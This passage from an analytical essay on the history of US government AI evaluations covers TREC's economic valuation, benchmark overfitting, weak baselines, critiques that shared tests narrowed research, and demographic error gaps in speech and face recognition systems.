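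NIST's simpler solution was to pay for new tests. The speech programme recorded new material for its main rounds, and TREC's assessors write new topics each year. Developers could tune on old tests as much as they liked, because anyone who had only learned the old items would score poorly on the next one. There were lapses, such as when the National Bureau of Standards reused 40 sentences in October 1987. New tests are also expensive, and they make scores from different years hard to compare.

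Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." Under statistical principles, researchers should have kept test data locked away, Hardt writes, but most of them put it on the internet.

Evidence that developers merely fit their models to a shared test is surprisingly hard to find. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes how Benjamin Recht built a new test set by the same process as a widely used old one and ran years of published models on it. The models scored lower on the new test but ranked in the same order, and the post quotes Recht as "frankly flabbergasted" by the outcome. If developers had merely been fitting the old items, the models with the best old scores should have lost their lead.

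*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants can check their progress repeatedly against one test set, but a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The paper compared scores on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

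Part of the explanation is that real developers, unlike the coin-flipper, change a system because they think the change will help with the task. They also borrow so much from one another that their systems make many of the same mistakes. If two systems agree on 95 percent of 10,000 items, chance can affect the gap between their scores only through the other 500, and the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 percentage points. It would be about twice that for two systems with 10 percent error rates and unrelated mistakes.

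Methods can keep the same ranking even when the data changes a lot. Hardt describes ImageNot, a noisy collection of web data that researchers made the same size as ImageNet, the main photograph-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, but as different as possible in every other way. When they retrained the important ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as before. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. The ranking is enough for a researcher choosing which method to build on, but someone deciding whether a system makes too many mistakes to use needs the error rate, which a reused benchmark gets wrong.

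Hardt doubts that even the rankings will hold for language models. These models train on text from the web, and a worse one may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. Training every model on the same task-specific examples before the test can correct for this. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the leaders. Using models as judges doesn't solve the shortage of people able to grade the best systems. When the systems are at least as good as the judge, the best possible statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

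## How much of the progress can be credited to the evaluations?

Speech recognisers, search systems and translation programs all improved while the government was testing them, but they might have improved anyway. Measuring what the tests contributed requires knowing what would have happened without them. Economists have made one formal attempt to estimate this, for TREC.

### Asking the researchers

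In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to work out what TREC had been worth since 1991. Rowe and colleagues, who did the study, first considered asking researchers how much time and money TREC had saved them. The researchers found this hard to estimate, and many of those in companies thought they would have worked on something else without TREC.

The team turned to contingent valuation, a method in which economists survey people about what something that isn't bought or sold, such as clean air, is worth to them. NIST's survey plan was to advertise on TREC's mailing list, which reached about 500 people, and in a newsletter for about 1,700 search researchers. Everyone who answered would enter a draw for a $400 music player. The survey drew 404 responses. Rowe and colleagues analysed the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations, 74 of whom put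 a dollar value on TREC's past benefits.

The valuation worked like an auction. Each respondent saw a dollar figure and said whether TREC had contributed at least that much to their organisation's research. A "yes" brought up a higher figure and a "no" a lower one. In slightly simplified form,

figure shown = (M + N × V × P) × X

M is the yearly membership fee for a data library, $20,000 for a university or $200,000 for a company. N is the number of search researchers in the organisation, V is the yearly cost of employing one (about $146,000), and X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. P is a percentage that starts at 50 and changes with the respondent's answers. A company with ten researchers and ten years of use would first see (200,000 + 10 × 146,000 × 0.5) × 10, or $9.3 million. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the first figure in such a game can influence people's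 final answers.

TREC cost $29 million from 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2 million, DARPA $5.9 million and other agencies, including the NSA and the CIA, $10.1 million. Survey respondents valued the benefits at $105 million, and the team raised this to $153 million by extrapolating to organisations that had not answered. After discounting future money at 7 percent a year, the team estimated a return of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent.

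The sample favours TREC, because 91 of the 93 US respondents had used its test collections and someone who found TREC useless had little reason to fill in the survey. The total also depends on a few companies. Private firms accounted for $90 million of the $105 million, and answers from 13 search and software companies ranged from $0.1 million to $27.6 million. Without the highest answer, which is about a quarter of the total, the return would be about $2.60 on the dollar before discounting.

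The team also assumed that, without TREC, nobody would ever have set up anything like it. They thought another agency might eventually have done so, in which case TREC's contribution was to start such evaluations sooner. The cost estimate included entrants' travel and fees but not their working time.

The dollar figures could instead understate TREC's value, because they count benefits to researchers but not to the people who used better search engines as a result. If TREC improved commercial search even slightly, its value to the public could be far larger than $153 million.

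A rougher check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of TREC. Including entrants' travel and fees, the programme cost $30 million. At the study's labour rate, that would have paid for about 11 researchers for 19 years. The survey plan listed 125 universities and companies doing search research, so TREC broke even if it saved each of them about one month of one person's work a year. That saving is easy to believe, since judging the documents for one year's topics could take a person most of a year.

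### A third of the improvement in web search?

Rowe and colleagues asked respondents to imagine searching the web of 1999, on a 1999 computer, with a search engine from 2009. On average, respondents thought they would find what they wanted 215 percent faster than with a 1999 engine, and they credited TREC with 32 percent of the improvement. The study's dollar totals do not include these estimates.

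Both numbers are averages of guesses, mostly by people who used TREC in their work. Rowe and colleagues called these estimates highly subjective and did not put a dollar value on the time saved.

They also explained the first number incorrectly, taking it to mean that people could find information in about half the time. A search that is 215 percent faster runs at 3.15 times the old speed and takes less than a third of the time. "About half" would be right if they meant 2.15 times the old speed, which fits their next calculation. Americans spent about 8.6 billion hours on search sites between 1999 and 2009, and multiplying by 2.15 gives the study's estimate of the 18.6 billion hours they would have spent if search engines had never improved.

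That multiplication assumes search engines were as good in 1999 as in 2009. If their speed instead rose steadily over the decade, the time saved would be about 7 billion hours, not 9.9 billion, and TREC's share would fall from about 3.2 billion hours to 2.2 billion. Even the lower estimate assumes that people with worse search engines would have kept searching until they found everything, though Rowe and colleagues thought they would more likely have searched less.

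NIST left these caveats out of its publicity. Its 2011 press release, *Information Retrieval Research Conference Adds Tracks on Health Records, Crowd-sourcing and Micro-blogging*, attributes about a third of the decade's advances in web search to TREC without mentioning that the figure came from asking researchers for their best guess.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, gave Rowe and colleagues a reason to doubt the 32 percent share. He had written that TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval", but he told them that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with the amount of text that search companies were handling. Those years make up most of the decade that the 32 percent estimate covers.

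TREC had tried to keep up, with five new test collections in seven years, according to *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004). But search companies were also developing their own methods, such as using the links between pages to judge which pages mattered. In a 2001 comparison, four commercial search engines were notably better than a leading TREC method at finding the web page of a named company, university or person.

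At least one commercial search engine drew directly on work published at TREC. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked Varian, then also at Berkeley, to suggest experts on search. This led him to a formula that William Cooper, a recently retired colleague, had published at TREC, and Brewer built the Inktomi search engine on it. Since Cooper had also worked at Berkeley, Brewer might have found the formula without TREC.

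*Information about Information* (Link, Rowe and Wood, 2011), a statistical study by members of the same RTI team, found that research organisations that used TREC's output had relatively better search performance. The study has a similar weakness, because the better groups may have been more interested in using that output.

### Did search systems get better?

Cornell University's tests of its search program, SMART, are better evidence than the survey. Cornell's researchers entered SMART in TREC every year. *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, by Voorhees and Harman, describes how they later ran each version from the first seven conferences, 1992 to 1998, on all seven years' ad hoc tests. Comparing versions on the same test removes the effect of changes in difficulty. The official scores could not show SMART's progress because they fell when NIST moved to harder and more realistic topics.

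The 1998 version of SMART did much better than the 1992 version on every test, and average scores roughly doubled. If the old program put three good documents in its top ten, the new one was likely to put six there. Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, whose 1997 analysis Rowe and colleagues cite, had put SMART's gains at 20 to 25 percent a year. At that rate a score doubles in three to four years, so most of the improvement must have come early. Harman and Buckley (2009), in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop*, confirm that progress had leveled off by 1998. They consider SMART's progress representative of the field because other leading systems performed about as well.

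The Cornell team could have tuned the later versions on the earlier tests, which would exaggerate their progress. But the 1998 version also beat the older ones on the 1998 test, whose documents NIST's assessors had not yet judged when the team submitted its results, so tuning on old answers can't explain all of the improvement.

Over the next decade, by contrast, published scores on TREC's ad hoc collections showed no upward trend. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the results that researchers had published on TREC collections at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. The short version of the study, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), covers 108 papers. Many of them claimed statistically significant improvements, but only three papers beat the best automatic run from the original TREC on any of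 the ad hoc collections. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, did better on the 1998 collection than all but four of the results published after its release.

The papers could all report real gains because each research group chose its own baseline, the system it was trying to beat. Suppose ten groups each start with a mediocre system that scores 0.20 and raise it to 0.22. Every group can truthfully report a 10 percent improvement. If each group had improved the previous group's system by 10 percent, the tenth system would score 0.52. Instead, the field has ten systems at 0.22, and a program from 1998 may already score 0.30.

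The two findings are compatible. Cornell's team compared each version of SMART with its own earlier versions, in years when SMART was also tested against the best rival systems every autumn. Armstrong and colleagues studied a later period, when most researchers chose their own baselines.

After TREC's ad hoc task ended, researchers still had the old collections but no yearly contest. The loss of the contest can't have started the plateau, because SMART had stopped improving by 1998, while the contest was still running. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the contest had been driving progress or that data alone was not enough. The loss of the contest probably does help explain why so few people noticed the plateau for a decade.

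Harman and Buckley give two other causes. Researchers had moved on to newer tasks, such as web search and searching across languages, and they had run out of techniques that helped with most topics. Many systems, for example, used pseudo-relevance feedback, in which the program searches once, assumes the top results are relevant, adds words from them to the query, and searches again. In 2003, researchers tested this technique on seven leading systems and found that it improved results by 10 to 20 percent on average but made them worse for some topics.

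Researchers at the same six-week workshop spent between 11 and 40 hours of work per topic finding out why 45 searches had gone badly. They concluded that existing techniques could have significantly improved well over half of the searches if a program had been able to select the right technique for each one. A developer can learn very little from an average score about which technique a search needs.

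### Was there really a plateau?

Armstrong and colleagues' finding needs some qualification. They did find continuing improvement on a web search task from 2003. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) also points out that the original graphs mixed different kinds of test. Some systems had received only a topic's short title, while the record usually came from a system that had received the full description. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared title-only results with title-only records, they found that researchers had beaten the record more than once on every collection they checked. On two collections, most published results had beaten it.

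But they agreed that weak baselines were a serious problem. They took six methods for making search results more varied and applied them to 71 runs from TREC's web track. A method that significantly improved a weak system often failed to improve a strong one, and sometimes made it worse. Testing on several weak systems didn't solve this. They also found that researchers were still using weak baselines seven years after the original warning.

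The problem came back with neural networks. In 2018 a critic noticed that two recent neural methods, both presented as improvements, scored no better than a well-tuned older system that matched words and expanded queries. The next year, researchers checked more broadly and found no upward trend in published results on a widely used 2004 TREC collection. The best scores were about ten years old. When the researchers added five neural models to a strong older system, only one produced a significant improvement.

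Soon after these results, researchers obtained large gains in neural ranking from BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018 after training it on billions of words of general text. The replications showed that some early claims about neural search were false, but they were a poor guide to what neural networks would achieve. TREC's old collections helped expose the false claims, but Google had trained BERT on data unrelated to TREC.

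### Computers, data and customers

Faster computers directly explain little of SMART's improvement, because a search program returns the same list on a slow machine as on a fast one. They may have helped indirectly by letting the Cornell team try more ideas and use methods that search twice. Computing power is a much stronger alternative explanation for the progress in speech recognition. The deep neural networks that cut error rates after 2009 needed far more computing power than the methods they replaced, and a yearly test could not have supplied it.

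The growth of the web also gave developers more text and translations to learn from, and statistical translation systems tend to improve with more examples whether or not anyone holds a contest. But data is only partly a rival explanation, since DARPA paid for much of the data in its own programmes.

Commercial demand for search was large by the 2000s. According to census figures that Rowe and colleagues reprint, revenue at US web search companies rose from $5 billion in 2004 to $12 billion in 2007, while TREC cost about $1.5 million a year. The 44 companies in the survey plan spent $31.6 billion on research and development in 2006. If only 1 percent of that went to search, they spent about 200 times TREC's annual budget on it.

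Demand is a weaker explanation for progress in the 1990s. SMART made most of its gains when web search companies were new or did not yet exist, and the established search services had been reluctant to adopt statistical ranking. This timing fits Varian's view that TREC mattered more in its first decade than in its second.

### Why is there no clean comparison?

Researchers could separate these causes by training an old speech recogniser on modern data with modern computers, training a new one on the old data, and running both on the same test. This would show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more data and computing, but not whether a contest had led anyone to the better methods.

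To judge how much the evaluations contributed, one would need to know how fast the field was improving before they began. That is hard to measure because there was usually no common score before then. For search, the Cornell method offers a way around this problem. SMART dates from the 1960s, and running its versions from the 1970s and 1980s on TREC's topics would show whether progress sped up in 1992 or continued at the same pace.

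A comparison group would be even better, but every serious candidate was using the same tests. In the RTI survey, researchers outside the United States rated TREC's resources about as important to their work as U.S. researchers did, so other countries can't serve as a comparison for what would have happened without TREC.

Speech has no comparison group either. DARPA brought back funding, shared recordings and testing at nearly the same time, so nobody can tell which of the three caused the progress. The later gap in official telephone tests doesn't help answer this, because scores are missing for the same period.

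The effect of testing is also hard to isolate in machine translation. DARPA's human-rated tests of the early 1990s ended well before NIST began its open tests in 2001, so progress before and after 2001 can be compared. But BLEU, much larger collections of text and Google's entry all arrived within the next few years, and any of them could have caused a jump in quality after 2001.

### Which claims survive?

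TREC very probably repaid its cost, because it cost little and saved a lot of duplicated work. This would hold even if the survey's dollar figures were several times too high. The precise return of $3.35 to $5.07 per dollar invested is much less certain.

TREC probably also sped up research on search in the 1990s. SMART's scores doubled on fixed tests, and TREC could plausibly have caused this because its larger collections exposed faults in existing systems and rival groups could copy one another's fixes, as they did with BM25. How much of the doubling would have happened without TREC is unknown, and rerunning SMART's earlier versions would be a good place to start finding out.

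The claim that TREC produced a third of the improvement in web search could be true, but the only evidence for it is a poll of TREC's users. Varian's account and the 2001 comparison both suggest a smaller share for the later years.

In speech and translation, the tests helped DARPA justify the funding, so they deserve some credit for whatever that funding achieved. Nobody has measured how much faster the same researchers worked because they were being scored.

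## What did the shared tests discourage?

A contest can speed up a field and still narrow it, because researchers work on whatever raises the score. Critics have said this about the government's tests since the mid-1990s. Some thought researchers were dropping good methods too early, and others thought they had stopped asking what the systems were for or why they worked.

### Ideas that start out worse

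Bourlard (1995) gave a talk called *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, and Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) used the same title for a paper. Bourlard argued that laboratories had tuned the leading recognisers for years, so almost any sufficiently new approach would make them less accurate. Researchers who pursued only what lowered the word error rate would abandon new approaches before giving them a chance. He called this "the suppression of innovation" and described successful projects that had raised error rates along the way, in one case to 130 percent.

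Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, put the argument in terms of hills and valleys. Let P stand for all the design choices in a recogniser and F(P) for the resulting error rate. A researcher who accepts only changes that lower the error rate will reach the lowest point if F has a single valley. If F has several, the researcher will end up at the bottom of the nearest one and can reach a deeper valley only by first accepting a higher error rate.

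Suppose the standard method has an error rate of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, while a new method starts at 30 percent and its error rate falls by a quarter each year. The new method loses the first three yearly contests, with error rates of 30 percent against 20, 22.5 against 18, and 16.9 against 16.2. It would win the fourth, with 12.7 percent against 14.6, but only if researchers kept working on it after three losses.

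Machines certainly had room to improve. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that they often made more than ten times as many errors as people on quiet recordings of read speech. But researchers couldn't tell from this gap which new method deserved more time.

The argument is sound, but it applies to any field with a well-tuned standard method, whether or not anyone runs a contest. Hermansky and Morgan didn't blame only the tests. As reviewers and editors, they had rarely seen a paper that reported a failed idea, and they suspected researchers were censoring themselves. They also acknowledged that much of the 1996 paper had promoted its authors' own methods.

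DARPA gave these critics a place to publish. Its workshop proceedings included *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, in which Morgan, Ellis and colleagues described a broadcast-news recogniser that combined a neural network with hidden Markov models. They also studied how network size and the amount of training data affected each other. That was a good question, since larger networks and more data later helped the method prevail.

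Programme managers also kept moving the tests to harder speech and added noise and varied microphones, as a NIST chart reproduced in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* shows. Each move reduced the advantage of tuning to the old recordings. However, the tests were still scored by word error rate, and laboratories could retrain their existing systems on the new speech. Each new task was harder for the standard method but didn't give a new method time to mature.

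### The missing user

Karen Spärck Jones, who helped invent TREC's pooling method, thought the tests measured the wrong thing. *Automatic language and information processing* (Spärck Jones, 2001) reviewed six language technologies and summed up its advice as "Don't look at the system, look at its role".

In one example, a person searches for documents on modern laser printing. One relevant document is about lasers and has a paragraph on printing. Another is about printing and has a very similar paragraph on lasers. One search system ranks the first document 5th and the second 10th, and another system reverses them. Both systems get the same score, although the searcher will have learned different things by rank 10 and may want something different next.

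Another example is a spoken enquiry about travel. Suppose the system mishears part of the caller's request, asks a follow-up question, and gets what it missed from the answer. The conversation can take the same number of turns as it would have with perfect recognition. The scorer still counts the errors, though they didn't inconvenience the caller.

The problem was worse in the Message Understanding Conferences, where systems filled in database entries from news reports. Spärck Jones imagined a report that nationalists had kidnapped a foreign ambassador and had cited the misdeeds of the ambassador's country. The database entry could say the ambassador was kidnapped for being foreign, for being prominent, or for being an official representative. The right choice depends on what the database is for, which the organisers had never specified.

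Spärck Jones accepted that the tests had greatly improved speech technology, and that controlled tests are useful while a technology is immature. But she complained that researchers kept pursuing percentage gains in average precision after the basic methods of search had settled. At the list lengths people actually read, precision had stuck at 30 to 40 percent, and even laborious manual work on the queries raised it only to about 50 percent.

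Tests with real users are expensive because they need many people, and they are hard to repeat. DARPA did try something similar for automatic summaries, checking whether they helped people judge a document's relevance, sort documents into categories or answer questions. Spärck Jones thought the first two tasks demanded too little of the summaries.

The paper's examples are invented, so they show that a score can miss what users care about, but not how often this happens. Armstrong and colleagues later found that a decade of reported gains on TREC's old collections amounted to almost no overall improvement, which gives the complaint about percentage gains more weight than it had in 2001.

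### Numbers without explanations

Kenneth Church's *I did it, I did it, I did it, but...* (2017) describes overworked reviewers who turn straight to the table of results and look for the number in bold type. Church worried that the literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard". Years earlier, he had objected to a talk by an industrial researcher who reported excellent results but would not reveal the method. With neural networks, even the researchers often didn't know how their own systems worked.

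Church had learned the value of explanations in the 1970s, while working on programs to advise doctors. The doctors would not accept even correct advice from a program that couldn't justify it.

Reviewers who insist on evaluation can also reject a good idea. SIGIR, a leading conference on search, turned down the paper on PageRank, a method that ranks web pages by the links pointing to them. When Church later criticised the decision, prominent members of the SIGIR community defended it, saying the paper's evaluation was inadequate. The paper had about 10,000 citations by 2017. The rejection did little to hold PageRank back, because two of its inventors founded Google on it, but few research ideas have a company to develop them.

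Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht made a similar complaint in a 2017 award speech, comparing deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied bluntly that avoiding working methods because no theory explains them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light, as Koch and Peterson report. The history of speech recognition supports LeCun up to a point, since systems such as ANGEL lost even though linguists could explain every rule in them.

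Church calls leaderboards a "great" place for a paper to start and doesn't want to abolish them, but says the paper should then explain why its method won.

*State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) describes a related problem. Once researchers accept a benchmark, they can set aside their theoretical disagreements and try to beat the current best score. When the test becomes too easy, they build a harder one and continue as before. The contests had ended some fruitless arguments, but they could also discourage useful debate.

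### How one method took over

Koch and Peterson turned these complaints into a general theory. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA and NIST staff, academics and company researchers, and read the papers of the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford. They also analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading AI venues. Their theory starts from two ways scientists can decide what counts as progress in their field.

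| | "Organic" evaluation | "Formal" evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | Peer review and citation | Benchmarks, clinical trials |
| Who decides | The whole field, as researchers adopt a result or ignore it | A central organiser who sets the test |
| What counts | Many things, such as novelty, cost, simplicity and explanation | One or a few measurable things |
| How long it takes | Often years | Little time, once the test exists |

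Most sciences use both organic and formal evaluation. In Koch and Peterson's account, AI had weak organic evaluation until the mid-1980s and then relied increasingly on formal evaluation.

In their account, the tests did not narrow the field at once. From 1987 to 2011, researchers developed decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian networks and neural networks side by side. All of these were reasonably competitive on accuracy with the data and computers of the time, and reviewers still cared about other qualities too. For example, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could get credit for learning from little data. Tables that listed only accuracy later replaced most of these plots.

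The change came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet photograph-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size: AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, while LeCun's network had about 10,000. Its developers could train a network that large because they used graphics processors, which are chips made for video games.

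Koch and Peterson then counted papers on five approaches to AI. The number on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the number on the others stayed flat even though the field was growing very fast. They call the result a monoculture, after the practice of farming a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves the farmer with no other crop.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the paper, describes benchmarking and deep learning as a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks gained accuracy from extra data and computing power more reliably than other methods did. These networks were also so opaque that reviewers and theorists had little to judge except the score, which made the score matter more.

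The cost of training large networks reinforced the cycle. Universities could not afford it, so companies gained control of the research agenda, and they preferred the predictable gains from making networks bigger. Church told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters." The US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

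The paper counts are good evidence that the field narrowed, but weak evidence that the tests caused this. Researchers would also have moved to deep learning if it worked better, and counting papers can't separate the two explanations. The timing also weakens the case against the tests, because researchers kept using a variety of methods during some 25 years of scored contests. Koch and Peterson recognise this, and give data, computing power and company money a large role in their explanation.

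Koch and Peterson's own history also shows a field narrowing without any benchmark. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple neural networks could not solve certain problems. Minsky disliked the leading advocate of these networks and resented the publicity they attracted. By Koch and Peterson's account, the approach was then dead until the late 1980s. Two influential critics narrowed the field with a book, and the networks' supporters had no shared test on which to answer them.

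### Did the tests delay neural networks?

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) build on Koch and Peterson's history in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one use becoming important for another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. Ideas can also find a second use, but only if someone keeps them alive in the meantime. The paper argues that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by making it harder for currently uncompetitive ideas to survive.

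Lotfi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks delayed neural machine translation and eventually validated it. Researchers had tried the neural approach by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s. A new system had to match years of tuning, software and training recipes before its scores were competitive.

Some of Lotfi and colleagues' other examples are less convincing. The attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh different parts of a text, came out of translation research and later became central to language models. They credit a community with its own standards of evaluation. But by then translation researchers had been tuning their systems to BLEU for a decade, despite its flaws, so the example is a better argument for keeping a variety of fields and tests than for having fewer tests. They also cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks,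 in which one network makes fake images and another tries to spot them. The paper did not claim better results than its rivals, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

There is little sign of a long period in which laboratories could have trained winning neural networks but didn't, as we would expect if the scores had been the main obstacle. In the 1990s training was slow and unreliable on ordinary processors, and custom parallel chips were too expensive. Andrew Ng and his students showed in the late 2000s that graphics processors could make training much faster. By 2012 deep networks had won in both speech and photograph recognition.

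The tests mainly confirmed that neural networks worked. They probably also delayed networks somewhat by discouraging work on them, though nobody can say by how many years. If more people had worked on networks around 2000, they might have found better training methods or tried graphics processors sooner. But speech researchers switched methods quickly once networks outperformed the alternatives on recordings everyone knew, and that would have been much harder without a shared test.

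The funding system that the tests replaced was not very open to new ideas either. DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for decades grants of two to three million dollars a year went to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon with few conditions. Students of the right people counted as insiders. Feigenbaum recalled that the grantees helped the agency plan its next projects, and that agency staff themselves wrote the military justifications for the grants.

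This money, and the period as a whole, did produce ideas. Hidden Markov models date from the 1960s, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks have "harvested more" than they have planted. But the early field lacked a way to find out which of its ideas worked. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt accepts the ethical and political case against benchmarks but still calls their success in driving progress undeniable.

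### What accuracy leaves out

For AI risk, the work that the scores didn't capture matters more than the delay to neural networks. A table of accuracy figures doesn't show whether a developer has made a system easier to explain or made it fail safely, and a change that slightly lowers accuracy may also lower the system's ranking. Hermansky and Morgan wondered how speech recognition would have developed if researchers had concentrated from the start on rejecting unfamiliar words and noises. Most had instead built machines that chose among a fixed set of known words.

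Organisers can correct some of this by changing the test. DARPA's later RATS programme (Robust Automatic Transcription of Speech) used badly degraded recordings, and one group cut its word error rate on them from 70.2 to 57.6 percent with the help of neural networks. Robustness to noise is easy to test this way because noise doesn't change what the speaker said.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that other goals have no such answer key. Whether a photograph shows a bird is the same for everyone, but people have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation, or as behaviour in line with human values, and they disagree. Researchers have shown that some common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. The distinction fits explanation and alignment well, but it fits safety as a whole less well, because many safety failures are matters of fact.

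The proposed remedies conflict. Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to judge papers under several separate standards, so that a novel idea with poor scores could still be accepted, and they want time-limited funding for exploratory work. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* proposes a single, continuously updated and quality-controlled system of benchmarks. A single system would make cheating harder but give whoever ran it more power to decide what researchers neglect. The field already has some variety to build on, since *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) counts benchmarking as one of six approaches in use.

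Adding a safety score to the existing contests would be simpler, but it has its own risk. Developers might adopt the share of dangerous requests a model refuses as their measure of safety before anyone has checked how well it predicts harm. They would then raise that share as efficiently as speech researchers lowered word error rates, whether or not the models became safer.

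## What did the government's tests reveal about errors that harm people?

DARPA and NIST designed their speech, search and translation tests to rank systems by average performance. An average can improve for years while errors stay high for one group of people. The tests that revealed harm broke the results down by group or scored the harmful error itself. Even then, little changed unless somebody who could fix the problem saw the results and had a reason to act on them.

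### Whose speech do machines get wrong?

Suppose 95 percent of the words in a speech test come from people with a standard accent and 5 percent from people with a minority accent. A recogniser has a word error rate of 5 percent for the first group and 30 percent for the second, or 6.25 percent overall. Its successor has rates of 4 and 40 percent. The new system is much worse for the second group, but its overall rate falls to 5.8 percent, so a leaderboard would rank it higher.

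DARPA's researchers knew in the early 1990s that results varied more between speakers than between systems, but the main scores were averages across all speakers. *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, argues that people who built speech collections, including the Defense Department's telephone and newspaper recordings, measured them in hours and words and assumed that a big enough collection would be diverse.

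To see whether newer models had solved the problem, they tested 16 prominent systems that eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had released between 2021 and 2025. They used eight datasets of accented English that the developers had not used in their own evaluations. For each dataset, they compared the error rate for a standard American or southern British accent with the rate for the minority accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

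The gap shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight datasets. In one of these, a collection of accents from the British Isles, the gap had started to widen again, and the newest system's gap was as large as the average for the whole period.

There may have been some progress on the other six. With only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap has to be about −0.5 or stronger to be significant, so the test could miss a moderate improvement. Picking the worst accent in each dataset also makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical minority accent. But in the other improving dataset, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech had a gap of 10 points.

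Some later systems did worse than earlier ones. On one set of short sentences, Meta's MMS, which was built to cover more than 1,000 languages, had an error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, 65 points higher than that of the previous system in the series, a version of OpenAI's Whisper. A customer who switched to the newer system could have made things much worse for some users without knowing it. Across all the setbacks on those sentences, the average loss was 14.4 points for Nkore speakers and 2.6 points for Americans.

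Metzger and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Developers always test on mainstream American English, so they notice if a new system handles it badly. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took accents into account.

### False matches in face recognition

Face recognition is the best comparison because NIST used one programme to measure both how much errors fell and how they differed between groups. Developers send NIST their finished software, and NIST runs it on government photographs the developers have never seen.

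The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive). A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. A miss at a passport gate usually means the traveler has to try again, while a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

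Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Miss rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of 3, but false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and old people than for the middle-aged.

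Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the choice of training photographs affects these rates, though NIST did not investigate causes.

Most academic studies had hidden these differences by comparing miss rates at equal false match rates. Real systems usually use one threshold for everybody, so their false match rates differ between groups. NIST's test had also given developers little reason to fix the problem. NIST had given them some results by group since 2017, but Grother and colleagues acknowledge that a prime incentive for entrants was to reduce the overall miss rate.

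Tiny false match rates become important when software searches a large database. Let f be the chance of a false match in one comparison, and N the number of people in the database, none of whom is the person in the photograph. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N, or roughly N × f when that product is small

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. The software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A woman who isn't in the database then has an 18 percent chance of matching someone who is, while a man who isn't in it has a 0.8 percent chance, even though the database contains four times as many men as women.

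People drew opposite conclusions from the 2019 results. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, highlighted the higher false match rates for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, where an error could lead to a false accusation. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, stressed that some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false matches between demographic groups. Both were right, but a police force normally uses one algorithm, so the risk depends on which one it bought. Buyers could check individual algorithms in the more than 1,200 pages of charts that NIST published.

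### Did the differences shrink after 2019?

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the error rate in NIST's tests fell between 2020 and 2025 to a third of its 2020 level for comparing two good photographs, and to a fifth for searching mugshots. In January 2025, the best system for comparing photographs missed about one true match in 800. Yet the ten best systems still had, on average, about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.

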